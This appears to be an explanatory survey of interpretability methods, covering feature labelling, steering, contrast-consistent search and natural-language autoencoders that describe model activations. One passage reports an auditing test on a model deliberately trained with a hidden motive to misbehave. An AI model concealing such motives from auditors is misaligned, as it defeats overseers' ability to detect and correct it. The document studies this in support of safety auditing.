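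Text examples can be useless for features whose role is to influence the output. EleutherAI describes a feature that fired on punctuation and on function words such as prepositions. The labelling model found no pattern until it was given the words that the feature promoted, which included "she", "her" and "herself", so a better description was that the feature promotes female pronouns.

The list of promoted words is quick to compute, but it captures only a feature's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers. In EleutherAI's tests, adding the promoted words to the text examples did not significantly improve the labelling model's labels overall, and sometimes made them vaguer.

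Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example in which neither the text examples nor the promoted words distinguish two features. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, two features fired on the same word of the prompt. Both promoted words for green, and both had text examples about green in computer code. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. This second feature was involved in writing the numerical codes computers use for colours. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

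### Removing or strengthening a feature

Two features that fire identically can have different effects. Suppose features 1 and 2 always fire together with a strength of 1. One network computes its score for the word "green" as 3f₁ and another computes it as 3f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the strengths of the two features. Both networks have the same firing record and always give the same answers. Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 3 in the first network and has no effect in the second, so we can only learn which feature matters by intervening or inspecting the weights.

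Running interventions for every feature and every prompt takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to predict their results. Anthropic assembled ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be that feature. In the table, 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

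| Information about each feature | Average position of the right feature |
| --- | --- |
| Text examples | 0.457 |
| Text examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Text examples and connected later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Text examples were barely better than guessing, partly because the groups consisted of features that looked alike, so text examples may be more informative for other features. The connections to later features helped most. Anthropic ranked these connections by combining the weights between features with statistics on how the features fire together. Co-activation therefore helped predict a feature's effect, but only in combination with the weights.

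Strengthening a feature, which researchers call steering, can also have surprising results. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama the prompt "My favorite sport is", and it completed the sentence with baseball. When they slightly strengthened a feature for tennis, the completion changed to soccer, and it became tennis only at twice that strength. Strengthening a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed Llama's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, which remained the example at every strength they tried. A feature about coffee and health changed the completion for a favourite drink to coffee at a strength of 5, but to tea at 6 and 8.

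An intervention is therefore strong evidence of what a feature does on one prompt at one strength, but it is not enough to name the feature. Someone who saw only the tennis feature's effect at the lower strength might have called it a soccer feature. Ronge and colleagues conclude that, for safety, reliably predicting the effects of changing a feature is more important than settling what it represents.

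### Dictionaries built from known concepts

Researchers can choose the labels before learning the features, instead of labelling them afterwards. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

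The direction for "the single name is Mary" is the average of the activations over all sentences with that attribute, minus the average over all sentences. If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0). Adding the directions for a sentence's three attributes to the overall average approximates that sentence's activations. Researchers can edit the model's internal record of the name by replacing Mary's direction with Mike's.

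These supervised dictionaries show how well an SAE could do if it found the right concepts. Makelov and colleagues also used the known attributes to label SAE features. They scored each possible label by its precision, the share of the feature's firings that fit the label, and its recall, the share of fitting cases on which the feature fires. If a feature fires on 50 sentences, 40 of which have Mary as the single name, and there are 80 such sentences in all, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. The combined score, called F1, is

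2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62.

SAEs found interpretable features for the task. Some newer SAE designs, when trained on the task's own sentences, allowed edits about as effective as those made with the supervised dictionary. SAEs also tended to split what seems to be a single concept into many features.

The comparison suggests that unsupervised learning can find useful components, but the researchers still supplied the names. They took the three attributes from an earlier study that had worked out how GPT-2 Small does the task, and found that the choice of attributes was crucial. Nobody has such a list for most of what a language model does.

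### A search for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used contrast-consistent search (CCS) to look for one concept, truth, without labelled examples. They hoped to recover a model's knowledge even when its output is false. They relied on the logical relation between a statement and its negation, which cannot both be true or both be false. Like the analyst, they were trying to identify a concept by its relations, but they had more information than a firing record contains, because they wrote the questions and had the model's activations.

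They turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations for both. To remove the obvious difference between the two texts, they subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. They then trained a probe that assigns each text a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", training minimises the average of

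[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time by requiring one of the probabilities to be close to zero.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the resulting probes averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own adjusted answers and 83.7 per cent for probes trained with the correct labels. Placing examples with wrong answers before the questions reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but did not reduce the accuracy of CCS.

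But the formula has a relabelling symmetry of its own. If the two probabilities always add up to 1, reversing every answer leaves the result unchanged, so the method can sort answers into two groups but cannot identify which group is true. To evaluate the method, Burns and colleagues chose the assignment with the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers. They also describe how statements joined by "and" could, in principle, identify the true group without labels.

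Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the ambiguity is far greater than this. Let h be 0 or 1 for each question, assigned in any way, such as by whether the question contains an even number of letters. Let the probe give p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. Every assignment therefore achieves the lowest possible value, and 1,000 questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments.

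They also proved a version for probes that are not perfectly certain. If both probabilities for a question are replaced by one minus their values, the first term does not change, because p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 only changes sign before it is squared. With a corrected second term that treats p and 1 − p alike, the answers to any chosen set of questions can be reversed without changing the value of the whole formula.

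These proofs don't show that CCS will find a useless concept, because a simple probe cannot represent every assignment, and some are much easier to learn than others. But which assignment CCS finds depends on what is prominent in the activations, not on the logic of truth.

Farquhar and colleagues had Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the level of guessing, and many of the probes distinguished the two added words perfectly.

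In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, a character described as an expert whom everyone copies. Her opinions were random, but the probes learned to predict them instead of the reviews' sentiment. Even when the prompt described only her general attitude to a subject, almost half of the CCS probes learned her view on the questions that attitude affected.

Simpler methods that look for the largest differences in the activations, without using the logic of negation, gave similar results to CCS. In the original experiments, one such method was about 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS. This suggests that most of CCS's success came from the choice of text pairs, which already made truth, or something close to it, a prominent difference.

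*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove such distractions by grouping similar activations and adjusting each group separately before searching for knowledge. This could remove the difference between the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts, but the most prominent remaining difference might still not be truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have similar trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates would believe.

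A few labelled questions would narrow the possibilities much further. A classifier unrelated to truth has a one in 1,024 chance of getting ten balanced yes-or-no questions right, so ten known answers would rule out almost all such classifiers. They would rule out a classifier for what most educated people believe only if educated people get some of the questions wrong. Similarly, a few anchors can eliminate most of the possible meanings of feature 4,071, but they can't separate two meanings that agree on every anchor.

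### Translating activations into text

The newest methods train language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences, without a dictionary. *LatentQA* trains a model on activations paired with questions and answers about them. Researchers generate the answers automatically, so training requires cases where they already know something about what the activations contain.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that avoid this requirement in the main part of their training. Each system has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards texts that allow an accurate reconstruction, and the finished systems account for 60 to 80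 per cent of the variation in the activations.

Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the text is true, or even readable. Suppose the first part wrote "cat" wherever it now writes "dog", and vice versa, and the second part swapped the two words back. Every reconstruction would be just as good, but many of the descriptions would be wrong. The system is likely to use words in their ordinary senses because both parts start with a language model's knowledge of English. They are also first trained on summaries of the input text written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and a penalty during later training discourages the first part from drifting away from ordinary language.

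Some of the descriptions match what the model goes on to do. When Claude Opus 4.6 was halfway through a rhyming couplet, a description of its activations suggested that it was planning to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. In about half of the attempts, the rhyme changed as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house".

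Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a model deliberately trained to misbehave. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time when it had the autoencoders' descriptions but not the training data that caused the misbehaviour, and less than 3 per cent of the time with other tools.

However, the descriptions often contain invented details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. They could check these claims only because they had the original text, so claims about what the model was thinking are harder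 to check.

Translators can also add knowledge that the model under study does not have. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods, including *LatentQA*'s, on questions such as which currency a country uses. For Llama 3.1 8B, the *LatentQA* method answered 64 per cent correctly, but so did a copy of the model that was given only the original text. Success on these questions is therefore no evidence that the method reveals anything beyond the input. In another experiment, the translator had knowledge that the model under study lacked, and it tended to use that knowledge in its answers.

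This would be a serious problem for anyone using a translator to name feature 4,071. If the feature represented only the letters "coff", a translator could turn a weak hint of coffee into a fluent account of espresso and cafés. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to make such errors easier to find by first reconstructing a text from the activation, without reference to any question. People can then check that text before a model uses it to answer questions. If something is missing from the text, however, the translator may have left it out even though the activation contained it.

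Another approach, the Jacobian lens, uses a single linear map for each layer to read out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. It produces individual words rather than sentences, which leaves less room for a plausible but invented story, but people have to work out how the words fit together. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy data and more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

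Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help AI safety within 18 months. One reason is the concern that people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning will miss problems as more of its thinking goes unwritten. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve and use methods that inspect activations directly, such as the translators that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. Anthropic used these translators to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, but tries to confirm their findings by other means before fully trusting them.
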